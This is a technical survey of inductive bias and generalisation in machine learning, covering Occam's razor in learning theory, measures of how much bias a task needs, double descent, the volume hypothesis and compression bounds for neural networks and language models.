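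*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that regularisation, which trades some fit for a smaller penalty, can be sensible even for someone who doesn't believe that the truth is simple, because a lucky ranking can improve the error bound much more than an unlucky one worsens it. Suppose 100 nested spaces have VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weight. Ignoring δ, the penalty for space n depends on n + ln 100, or about n + 4.6, whereas minimising training error over the largest space gives a bound that depends on 100. The ranking therefore gives a better bound if the best hypothesis is in any of the first 95 spaces. At n = 25 the bound is little more than half as large, and at n = 100 it is only about 2 per cent larger.

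It hardly helps that the loss is small if the bound for the largest space was already too weak for the user. Sterkenburg replies that the user will probably be able to tell if the ranking is poor. A high training error in one of the small early spaces suggests that it is, and it is also a warning if the learner picks a hypothesis from far down the ranking. In either case the user can start again with another ranking.

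This is a reasonable argument for having some ranking, but it doesn't favour any particular one. In 2022, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared a simple space with a complex one and found that the penalty improved the bound when the truth was in the simple space and worsened it when the truth was in the complex one. Sterkenburg accepts this. He also hasn't proved that a method must trade fit for simplicity to have such guarantees, and he mentions cross-validation as a possible exception.

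Sterkenburg is more sceptical about Solomonoff induction. Its guarantee comes from giving some weight to every program in the mixture, and he doubts that describing the weights as a preference for simplicity adds anything. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is also weak, because for any computable predictor one can choose a language and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation. Sven Neth poses a related dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. They can respond to the predictor's uncomputability by using approximations, or to its dependence on a choice of language by saying that different versions agree in the long run. They can't do both, because the approximations need not agree even in the long run.

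Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to the learner and give up the search for an absolute notion of it. They prefer programs that the learner can describe briefly using everything it already has, such as its stored files, its software and the web. Someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can identify the whole text in a few words, and a learner with a 100-kilobyte interpreter on its disk needs only a pointer to it. If the pointer takes 20 bits, the interpreter adds about 139 examples to the number required at ε = 0.1, instead of 5.5 million.

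Their main theorem is that a rival can beat this version of Solomonoff's predictor only to the extent that the rival's program contains information about the data that the learner doesn't have. The result holds for logarithmic loss, up to a constant. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even using random numbers. In the example of the 19 numbers, a short program can settle on f(x) = x after one observation, but a program that settles on the cubic that early would need built-in information equivalent to the other two observations.

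This answers part of Sterkenburg's objection, since a learner can't freely choose the information it already has. But some choice of language remains, because the theorem's constant depends on a reference computer. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on one that keeps the constants small. The predictor is also still uncomputable. A computable approximation can compete with programs that are both fast and short, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the program's length and could be a factor of about 2^200 for a 200-bit program.

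The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that must give definite answers and is scored by its number of mistakes. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which their predictor would get every bit wrong, while either always answering 0 or always answering 1 would be right at least half the time. Even with the logarithmic loss, they guarantee only that no realistic rival will do much better, so their predictor may still do badly if no realistic rival predicts the data well.

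## How much inductive bias does a task need beyond its data?

A sample complexity bound gives the number of examples a learner needs for a given hypothesis space. One can also start from the examples and ask how much more information the learner needs to generalise from them. François Chollet proposed measuring this additional information with Kolmogorov complexity in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

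Chollet compares two programs. T is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training data, and S is the shortest that performs well enough on new cases. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

H(S given T) / H(S),

where H(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of S, and H(S given T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with T as its input. The ratio is near 0 if T already does well on new cases and near 1 if T is no help. (Chollet's text describes it as the fraction of S that T explains, but the formula gives the fraction that T leaves unexplained.)

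Another version also takes the learner's initial state as input. Suppose H(S) is 1,000 bits. T alone leaves 600 of them unexplained, but T and the learner's built-in structure together leave 150. The difficulty is then 0.6 in general and 0.15 for this learner, whose structure supplies 450 bits that the training data don't.

Chollet gives an example with points on a line. The training set has a negative example at −0.75 and a positive one at 0.15. The very short program "positive if x is above 0" fits both. The next point, −0.1, is positive, so the program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the shortest program for past cases may discard information that would have helped later. But this depends on the task, because the short program would have been right if −0.1 had been negative.

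No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so one can only approximate these ratios. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) interprets generalisation difficulty as the amount of editing needed to turn one program into another, and proposes an approximation based on this.

### Bits from the data and bits still needed

In 2023, Boopathy and colleagues replaced program lengths with shares of a hypothesis space. They draw a hypothesis at random from a wide reference set and define a task's inductive bias complexity as

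−log₂ P(the hypothesis generalises, given that it fits the training set).

A hypothesis generalises if its true error is no higher than a chosen threshold. If half of the hypotheses that fit the training data generalise, the task needs one bit of inductive bias beyond that data. If only one in 1,024 does, the task needs ten bits.

If the threshold is zero, there is an exact trade-off between data and bias. The target fits every correctly labelled training set, so the probability of drawing it is the probability of drawing a fitting hypothesis times the probability that a fitting hypothesis is the target. Taking logarithms,

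−log₂ P(fits) − log₂ P(is the target, given that it fits) = −log₂ P(is the target).

The first term is the number of bits the data supply, and the second is the number the learner still needs. Their sum doesn't depend on the training set.

In the example with five binary features, the reference set is all 2^32 functions, so the data and the inductive bias must together contribute 32 bits. The learner reached the target with four examples and a restriction to 243 conjunctions, and we can count these two contributions in either order.

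| Order | Restriction supplies | Examples supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction first | 24.08 bits (2^32 to 243) | 7.92 bits (243 to 1) | 32 bits |
| Examples first | 28 bits (2^28 to 1) | 4 bits (2^32 to 2^28) | 32 bits |

The definition counts the data first, so the inductive bias complexity here is 28 bits. Counting the restriction first would attribute 3.92 of those bits to the examples instead. Neither order is more correct, because those 3.92 bits come from using the examples and the restriction together.

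Each of the four labels provides one bit of information if the hypothesis space contains all functions, but they provide 2.92, 3, 1 and 1 bits if it contains only conjunctions. The first label provides 2.92 bits because only 32 of the 243 conjunctions label 10110 positive. It also affects the predictions for other instances, which no label does when the space contains all functions.

A label doesn't always provide more information in the smaller space. A negative first label would have left 211 conjunctions and provided only 0.2 bits. If every conjunction is equally likely to be the target, the first label provides 0.56 bits on average. But finding the target among the conjunctions takes only 7.92 bits, so an average first label provides 7 per cent of the information needed, compared with 3 per cent among all functions.

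### Allowing some error

The sum need not stay constant if the learner may make some mistakes. A hypothesis with a small true error can still get a training example wrong, and the definition then excludes it even though it would have been good enough. The sum becomes

−log₂ P(generalises) − log₂ P(fits, given that it generalises),

and the second term grows as more examples exclude more of the good hypotheses.

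Suppose all 32 instances are equally likely and the learner may have a true error of up to 1/4, or eight mistakes. The table shows how many functions meet this standard after training on different instances.

| Examples | Bits from data | Bits still needed, no error | Bits still needed, error up to 1/4 | Sum with error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 8.16 | 8.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 5.81 | 9.81 |
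| 8 | 8 | 24 | 3.72 | 11.72 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.74 | 16.74 |
| 24 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 24 |

The first four labels supply four bits but reduce the bias needed by only 2.35 bits. After 24 examples, the learner needs no bias because it can get all eight remaining instances wrong and still meet the standard.

With random examples, a bound in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows when the need for bias almost disappears. If the reference set gives the target a probability p, it is enough to have

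(ln(1/p) + 6 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than a share δ of the fitting hypotheses have a true error of ε or more. For p = 2^(−200), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1,608 examples. A learner that starts 200 bits away from the target then needs less than a tenth of a bit of further bias to keep its error below 0.1.

That calculation requires knowing p. Bernstein and Yue avoid this in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) by using the share of the reference set that fits, which depends only on the training data. If I is the natural logarithm of one over that share, the average true error of the fitting hypotheses is at most

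(I + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of examples. If one hypothesis in 2^100 fits 1,000 examples, the limit is 0.08 with 95 per cent confidence. If only one in 2^1,000 fits, as when all functions are allowed and the instances are all different, the limit is 0.70, which is no better than guessing.

Bits are a less useful measure when labels are exact real numbers, because a single label can have infinitely many digits. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi count dimensions instead in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025). They assume noiseless labels and a smooth model that can represent the target exactly. If the model has D parameters and the parameter settings that reproduce the target form a set of dimension D₀, then after at most D − D₀ + 1 examples, a setting chosen at random from those that fit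 the data has zero true error with probability 1. For example, a model with a million parameters would need at most 1,001 examples if the settings that reproduce the target had 999,000 dimensions. With that many examples, the learner needs no further bias to choose among the settings that fit.

### The 2023 estimate for real tasks

Nobody can list all the functions that might classify photographs, so Boopathy and colleagues derived an upper bound on the inductive bias needed and approximated it with a similar count of dimensions.

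They assume that the images in each class lie on an m-dimensional sphere, where m is the number of independent ways the images vary. They estimate m from the distances between neighbouring images. The reference set contains all band-limited functions on these spheres. A band-limited function is a weighted sum of waves up to a maximum frequency. The maximum depends on the smallest distance between two images from different classes, so that the functions can vary quickly enough to tell such images apart.

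Let E be the number of waves below the maximum frequency, and d the number of classes. Each function has d outputs on each of d spheres, and each wave needs two coefficients, so it takes 2d²E numbers to specify a hypothesis. A training example fixes the d outputs for one image and so removes d dimensions. After n examples, the fitting hypotheses have

2d²E − nd

dimensions.

The estimate treats the fitting hypotheses as a disc with that many dimensions, and the good ones as a smaller disc around the target. If the larger disc has k times the radius of the smaller, the share of good hypotheses is k raised to the power −(2d²E − nd). The inductive bias complexity is therefore about

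(2d²E − nd) log₂ k.

More examples also reduce k, because new images are then closer to training images, but k falls only as n^(−1/m). With m = 48, a million times as many examples would reduce k by a quarter. More data therefore reduces the required inductive bias mainly through the term nd, which makes the fall nearly linear.

The number of waves, E, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. Dividing each dimension into ten sections gives 10^m cells, so each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by ten, and a function can have a different output in each cell. The number of cells grows as the mth power of the resolution. With 48 dimensions, halving the width of the sections multiplies the number of cells by 2^48, or about 280 trillion.

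| Task | Estimated dimension m | Inductive bias complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14 | 10^16 bits |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 19 | 10^31 bits |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 27 | 3 × 10^32 bits |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 48 | 10^41 bits |

Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters, requires about 10^145 bits of inductive bias. The learner receives one example of each of 20 letters from an unfamiliar alphabet and has to return a classifier for them. The letters are simpler than photographs, but each input consists of 20 images, so their dimensions add up.

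The same effect means that combining tasks requires much more inductive bias. Recognising one MNIST digit takes about 10^16 bits, but recognising two unrelated digits together takes at least 10^26, because the reference set includes functions in which each digit affects the reading of the other. A designer who makes the learner process the digits separately supplies nearly all of those bits with one decision. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that neural networks may supply such large amounts of bias by breaking inputs into parts with fewer dimensions.

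On these figures, training data hardly matter, since ImageNet's 1.3 million images remove only about 10^9 of roughly 10^40 dimensions. Boopathy and colleagues explain that, without strong restrictions, a training example constrains the function only nearby, whereas built-in structure can constrain it everywhere.

The numbers are very rough. Under the formula, the need for inductive bias would reach zero at about 10^37 images, but Boopathy and colleagues also calculate that it would take about 10^153 images to have one near every possible image. One of their appendices lists the inductive bias needed for ImageNet as 2.5 × 10^43 bits, a hundred times the figure in the main text. They say they aimed to capture general trends, not to produce precise estimates.

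### How much bias does an architecture supply?

Boopathy and colleagues also used the formula to compare architectures. They set the error threshold to each model's published test error and took the number of bits needed to reach it as the model's inductive bias. The table includes a linear classifier, three convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and BiT-L) and a vision transformer, ViT-H/14.

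| Model | CIFAR-10 (× 10^32 bits) | ImageNet (× 10^41 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.250 | 2.063 |
| AlexNet | 2.709 | 2.290 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.195 | 2.362 |
| BiT-L | 3.453 | 2.449 |
| ViT-H/14 | 3.513 | 2.461 |

These figures are test errors expressed on another scale. Halving the error adds one bit for each remaining dimension, or about 10^40 bits for ImageNet. Boopathy and colleagues observe that a better architecture generally adds more information on more complex tasks, but the larger number of dimensions of those tasks would produce this pattern by itself.

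The comparison also mixes the effects of architecture and data. Google trained BiT-L and ViT-H/14 on hundreds of millions of other images before adapting them to these tasks, and whatever they learned from those images counts as inductive bias under this method.

### Sampling hypotheses instead

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues tried a more direct method in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024). They drew trained hypotheses, measured their errors on test data, and estimated how likely such a hypothesis is to reach the desired error. The inductive bias needed is minus the logarithm of that probability, as before, but the researcher must now state which distribution the hypotheses come from.

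They used two distributions. One is a kernel space, whose functions are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on images. They drew 100,000 functions from it, conditioned on the training data. The other consists of fully connected neural networks with nine hidden layers of 512 units. They trained 100 of these with different random starting weights and example orders.

| Task | 2023 upper bound | Kernel space | Neural network space |
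|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling an inverted pendulum | 4.41 × 10^9 bits | 29 bits | 1.0 bits |
| MNIST | 1.48 × 10^16 bits | 2,568 bits | 37.6 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 × 10^32 bits | 2,670 bits | 327.3 bits |
| Omniglot | 1.79 × 10^145 bits | 2,857 bits | 1,925.6 bits |

(The Omniglot task in the two newer columns has five letters instead of 20, and the pendulum task also differs somewhat.)

For CIFAR-10, starting from trained networks instead of kernel functions reduces the inductive bias needed by about 2,340 bits. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing neural networks at all supplies much more bias than choosing one network architecture over another. The reduction is much smaller for Omniglot, where a plain network has no built-in assumption that the new image should match one of the examples supplied with it.

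The new figures are more plausible than the old ones but still rely on extrapolation. A need for 327 bits means that about one trained network in 10^98 would reach the desired error. With a sample of 100 networks, the researchers could directly measure probabilities only down to about one in 100, or seven bits. To estimate smaller probabilities, they fitted a chi-squared distribution to the observed errors and calculated the probability in its far tail. They derive that shape for models whose outputs are linear in their parameters and whose parameters are normally distributed. The kernel space meets these conditions, but ordinary trained networks might not.

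When the researchers use the method to compare architectures, many score 0 bits, including AlexNet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This would mean that a typical plain network does at least as well, which would be surprising for CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks usually have a clear advantage. The reason may be that the method needs squared errors, and the researchers set these equal to the published classification error rates. If the squared error is averaged over ten outputs, a model that always outputs 0.1 for every class has an error of 0.09, so this conversion would treat it as equal to a classifier that is right 91 per cent of the time.

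### What survives a change of reference set

Boopathy and colleagues (2023) test their measure by considering other targets for ImageNet. The estimate would still be 3.55 × 10^41 bits, as for the real labels, if every image had the target output zero or if the target were a random function from the reference set. All functions in the set have equal weight, so a simple target is as hard to single out as a complicated one. In the five-feature example, too, "everything is negative" takes 32 bits, like every other function.

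For the zero target, one could instead choose a reference set of only functions that don't vary at the irrelevant resolutions. That set would contain just the target, so the task would need no bits. The same task can therefore need 0 bits or more than 10^41, depending on the reference set.

None of these figures can therefore be read as the amount of bias a task needs in itself. The ratios between tasks also vary from one estimate to another. CIFAR-10 needs about 10^16 times as many bits as MNIST by the 2023 bound, nearly nine times as many in the network space, and only 4 per cent more in the kernel space. The width of the kernel's bumps may explain the last result. Two images at a distance of 2.4, the smallest distance between different MNIST digits in the 2023 paper, have a kernel value of only 0.06. An example has little influence even on quite similar images, so the space may behave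 much like a lookup table on both tasks.

The ranking of the four tasks is the same in all three columns, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular choice. But a reference set of mainly good solutions to Omniglot would reverse it. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about simplicity in *Solomonoff Induction*, arguing that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so has some simplicity bias. He regards identifying the particular bias of neural networks as only a starting point for explaining why they generalise.

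The identity holds for any reference set, as long as we use the same one throughout. We can then use it to calculate how much a restriction saves on a given task, such as the 24.08 bits saved by choosing conjunctions. I think this is the best use of the measure, because a designer usually wants to compare two ways of building a learner and can state the set that both start from.

### Later measures

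Scherlis and Belrose apply similar accounting to a single trained network in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). They estimate the probability that a network with random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained one. The negative logarithm of this probability measures everything that training added, so it corresponds to the total in the identity and doesn't separate data from bias. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability is about one in 10^360,000,000. This equals about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 16 or 32 bits normally used to store one. The true number of bits may be lower, because the method tends to underestimate the probability.

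Comparing networks may be more informative than the total. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra objective that made it do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the one that generalised worse had a lower probability, and so more bits.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko come closer to measuring the 2023 definition directly in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). Their networks have about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A program changes a few weights at a time and favours moves to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited less often. Once it visits all the combinations about equally, how much it had to favour each one shows how common that combination is. This gives the relative number of fitting networks at each test accuracy, within a range of ten percentage points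 around the most common one.

Pakman and colleagues did this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. As the training set grew, networks trained by gradient descent generally had less of an advantage over randomly chosen networks that also fit the training data. This agrees with the trade-off, since with more data a task should need less bias from the training procedure. However, the networks and training sets were small.

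*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) proposes a term for the mismatch between a learner's bias and the task, but describes the term's theoretical relation to earlier measures of bias as unclear.

You also can't tell from a number of bits which hypotheses a learner prefers. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues try to recover that preference in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026). They assume that training has in effect minimised the training loss plus some unknown penalty. At the minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty must cancel, so the penalty's slope can be calculated from the loss's. Suppose a model has one weight w, its loss is (2 − w)²/2, and training stops at w = 1.5, where the loss has a slope of −0.5. If the penalty has the form λw²/2, its slope there is 1.5λ, which must equal 0.5, so λ is 1/3.

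Rudoler and colleagues used this method to recover known penalties and the preference for small weights that theory predicts when training stops early. They also used it to estimate the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The method can only find penalties whose form the researcher has proposed, and a close match between the slopes doesn't guarantee that training with the estimated penalty would produce the same network.

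## Why do neural networks generalise when their hypothesis space can fit anything?

A neural network's hypothesis space contains every function it can compute with some setting of its weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that for ordinary image classifiers, this space includes functions that fit random labels. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes at random, then trained the usual networks with the usual settings.

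| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

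The two runs of the Inception network use the same hypothesis space, training method and images. Training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by 14 percentage points with true labels and by 90 with random labels. A guarantee that depends only on the size of the hypothesis space must hold for both runs, so it must allow a gap of 90 points and can't explain why the gap is only 14 with true labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label experiment also counts against the idea that training only ever reaches a small part of the hypothesis space, which would make the effective space much smaller. In that experiment, the same training procedure found the functions that fit the random labels.

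Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting n instances with d features takes only 2n + d weights. The network projects the instances onto a line, which puts them in order. Each of its n hidden units outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises, and the thresholds alternate with the instances. Only the first unit affects the first instance, so its output weight can be set to give the right label. Only the first two units affect the second instance, so the second weight can correct the first unit's error there, and each later weight can do the same for its own instance. For the 50,000 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights.

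The preferences that designers deliberately build in explain only part of why neural networks generalise. Without random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, the Inception network's test accuracy fell from 89 to 86 per cent. On ImageNet, turning off all such measures reduced accuracy more, from 78 to 60 per cent, but that is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

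### How a learner can fit noise and still predict well

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. Statisticians call it benign if the learner still predicts well on new data. This can happen in a simple linear model.

Suppose a model's prediction for an instance x is a + b_x, where all instances share the weight a and each instance has its own weight b_x. The model can fit any labels because the weights b_x form a complete lookup table. The correct label for every instance is +1, but ten of the 100 training labels are wrongly recorded as −1. The model can fit all 100 by setting a to zero and storing each label in its own b_x, but it then predicts 0 for every new instance.

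The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here a is 80/101, or about 0.79, and the individual weights are 0.21 for the correctly labelled examples and −1.79 for the mislabelled ones. This solution reproduces all 100 labels, including the ten mistakes, but predicts 0.79 for every new instance, which has the right sign. Its squared weights add up to 37, compared with 100 for the lookup table, because it stores what the examples have in common once, in the shared weight, instead of 100 times.

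Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. If all the weights start at zero, it finds the minimum-norm solution of a linear model, even without an explicit preference for small weights. Each step adds multiples of the training instances' feature vectors to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of those vectors. Any other solution that fits the data differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to all the training instances, which makes its weight vector longer. In the example, the first step changes *a* by 80 times as much as any individual weight, because most of the training instances change it in the same direction.

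### Double descent

The same preference can make a larger model better than a smaller one. Suppose instances have 200 independent, normally distributed features, and the target is a weighted sum of them. The first five features account for 30 per cent of the target's variance, and the other 195 share the rest equally. The learner has 100 examples with exact labels and uses only the first p features. If several sets of weights fit the examples, it chooses the one with the smallest norm. The table, calculated from standard formulas, gives the average squared error on new instances, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

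| Features used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 1.09 |
| 90 | 4.3 |
| 100 | no finite average |
| 110 | 4.0 |
| 150 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.50 |

Up to 100 features, the error follows the familiar curve, falling and then rising as the model goes from too small to too large. At 100 features, exactly one setting of the weights fits the examples. That setting must also account for the effects of all the omitted features, which usually takes huge weights. With more features, many settings fit, and the smallest weight vector that fits shrinks as features are added. The error falls a second time and ends below its earlier minimum.

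Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this double descent in 2019 for neural networks and several other methods, and others later found examples from decades earlier. In 2023, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that for some of these methods, the second descent disappears if one counts the effective number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this analysis doesn't cover deep learning.

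In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) show how the choice of scaling can replace the choice of model size. They fit curves with Legendre polynomials, whose standard scaling makes high-degree polynomials smaller on average. A polynomial of degree ten needs a weight 4.6 times as large as a constant does for the same average effect, so the minimum-norm solution fits as much as possible with low degrees and uses high ones mainly for the remaining noise. They varied both the number of polynomials and the strength of this scaling. When there were fewer polynomials than examples, the number mattered a great deal and the scaling had no effect. When there were many more polynomials than examples, the number hardly mattered but the scaling did, although a wide range of values worked well.

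Low norm explains at most part of why neural networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a minimum-norm linear method and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error but raised the norm from 220 to 390. The linear theory carries over almost unchanged to extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training, but according to Lavie and colleagues, practical networks often operate far from that limit.

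### Why random weights favour some functions

Another possible source of bias is that different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others.

Even in a single unit, some functions come from many more weight settings than others. For example, a unit might label two binary features positive if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, with b, w₁ and w₂ each set to −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 12 produce "always negative" and four produce "always positive". Eleven more of the 16 functions of two binary features come from one setting each, and no setting produces the other three.

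A learner that picks at random among the settings that fit its examples can therefore generalise. Before it sees any examples, 18 of the 27 settings (67 per cent) label the instance 10 negative. If it then learns that 11 is negative, 17 settings remain, and 15 of them (88 per cent) label 10 negative. If all 16 functions had equal weight, the figure would be 50 per cent both before and after that example.

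Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found the same unevenness in deep networks in 2019. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, the probability that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. In 2025, Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Louis and colleagues weakened this bias by moving networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which random weights produce complex functions more often, and found that the networks generalised worse.

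Wilson's account of deep learning as a soft inductive bias covers both low norms and uneven volumes, because it requires only a flexible hypothesis space, a requirement to fit the data, and a preference for simpler solutions among those that fit. The lookup-table model above has all three. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov showed in 2020 that Gaussian processes, which start from an explicit prior over functions, can also fit random labels and still generalise from real ones, so neither behaviour is unique to neural networks.

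### Is gradient descent needed?

If random weights already tend to produce functions that generalise, the training method may hardly matter. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with a method they called guess and check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only for tiny training sets, because a random labelling of 32 examples in two classes has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being entirely correct.

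Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 images from two classes and a network with more than 10,000 weights. The same network could also fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. Yet the guessed networks reached test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions occupy much more of the weight space than bad ones.

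The comparison matched networks with similar training losses, after correcting for the size of their weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in slides for a talk that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the tie depends on SGD's starting weights. They reproduced it with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, at 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 for guessing, when SGD started from weights between −1 and 1. Such weights give very large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the examples correctly, and training practically stops. With the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing did no better with them, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't alter its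 classifications.

They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the examples, and it improved almost all of them. Wider networks helped SGD but made little difference to guessing, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. Extra layers generally made guessing worse and never clearly helped SGD, which suggests the architecture caused the harm, at least with so few examples.

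Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on a network's shape. Their learner has to recover a matrix from labels that are weighted sums of its entries, and it represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices. As these get wider, the entries of a random product become independent of one another. Fitting the training labels then provides no information about anything else, so guessing weights until they fit does no better than ignoring the data. Gradient descent still succeeds in a version of this problem with two weight matrices.

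Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. If the target also has rank one, as the theorem assumes, the probability that a fitting guess generalises approaches 1 because the bias from depth matches the target.

The amount of data matters as well. Peleg and Hein's experiments used at most 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues cite work from 2026 that used far more, and in which the most common kind of fitting network often did as well as one trained with carefully tuned SGD. They also found that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the number of examples grows from 30 to 600, which suggests that both results could be right.

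*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a randomly chosen network that fits the training data to generalise when there is enough data. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, can compute the target. A larger network, W units wide and D layers deep, can contain a copy of the small one in many ways, and slight changes to the copy's weights hardly alter its output. The weight settings that contain such a copy therefore fill enough of the larger network's weight space that, after n examples, a random network that fits them has an error of at most order wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling W doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

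The result also holds when a small share of the labels is wrong. If that share is ε, the limit is of order Wε, so for a network 1,000 units wide it becomes useless once about one label in 1,000 is wrong. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained tolerated much more noise than that.

### Compression bounds

The bounds based on description lengths and PAC-Bayes priors can differ for two networks of the same size, because a trained network may have a much shorter description than a list of its weights. If a network fits all 50,000 training examples and has a 36,000-bit description, its true error is at most 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence. For the small Inception network, 36,000 bits is only one bit for every 46 weights, so reaching this bound would take extreme compression.

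The network trained on random labels can't be compressed this way. Specifying 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and the network's description must almost always be about that long or longer, because anyone with the images could use it to recover the labels. With 166,000 bits, the bound on the error is 1.07, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1. A compression bound can therefore give a guarantee for the network that generalises, but almost never for the one that doesn't.

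Researchers obtained useful bounds of this type for image classifiers from 2019 onwards. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published the first for language models. These bounds guaranteed that models with up to 849 million weights would predict the next token (a word or part of one) better than random guessing. However, the models had to be trained in a restrictive way to make them compressible, and the compressed models wrote poor text.

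In those bounds, each document counted as one example. In a second paper the same year, Lotfi and colleagues counted each token instead, which allowed much milder compression and extended the bounds to LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. A rough calculation shows why this helps. With two bits per weight and two trillion training tokens, a model of that size has about 14 training tokens per bit. If the tokens were independent, the error rate on new tokens would exceed the training error rate by at most 0.16. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the actual proof uses an inequality for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones.

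The document-level bound limits the average loss on new documents from the same source. The token-level bound limits the loss on new continuations of contexts that occur in the training text, so it doesn't cover other contexts. Both bounds apply to the compressed model, and neither implies that the model's statements are true or that it will do well on text from other sources.

In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues used a similar bound to study models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, so the number of weights per token stays the same. But larger models have less variable losses and lose less accuracy when compressed, so the bound implies they should have smaller gaps between training and test performance.

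### Does "simplicity" explain the success?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the use of the word "simplicity" in many of these accounts. In these accounts, researchers identify a preference among the functions that fit, such as one for low norm or short description, call it a preference for simplicity, and conclude that it leads to good generalisation. In classical learning theory, a theorem links the simplicity of a whole hypothesis space to a small gap between training and true error, whether or not the space suits the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. They argue that calling the preference "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the task look like an application of Occam's razor.

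The lookup-table example supports them. Changing the prediction from a + b_x to a + 100b_x doesn't change which functions the model can compute. But fitting the labels with the individual weights b_x now adds much less to the norm, and the minimum-norm solution predicts 0.008 for new instances instead of 0.79. A preference for low norm therefore favours different functions depending on how the features are scaled. Pakman and colleagues have a related doubt about the volume hypothesis, because whether a network that fits the training set generalises depends on the target as well as on the training set.

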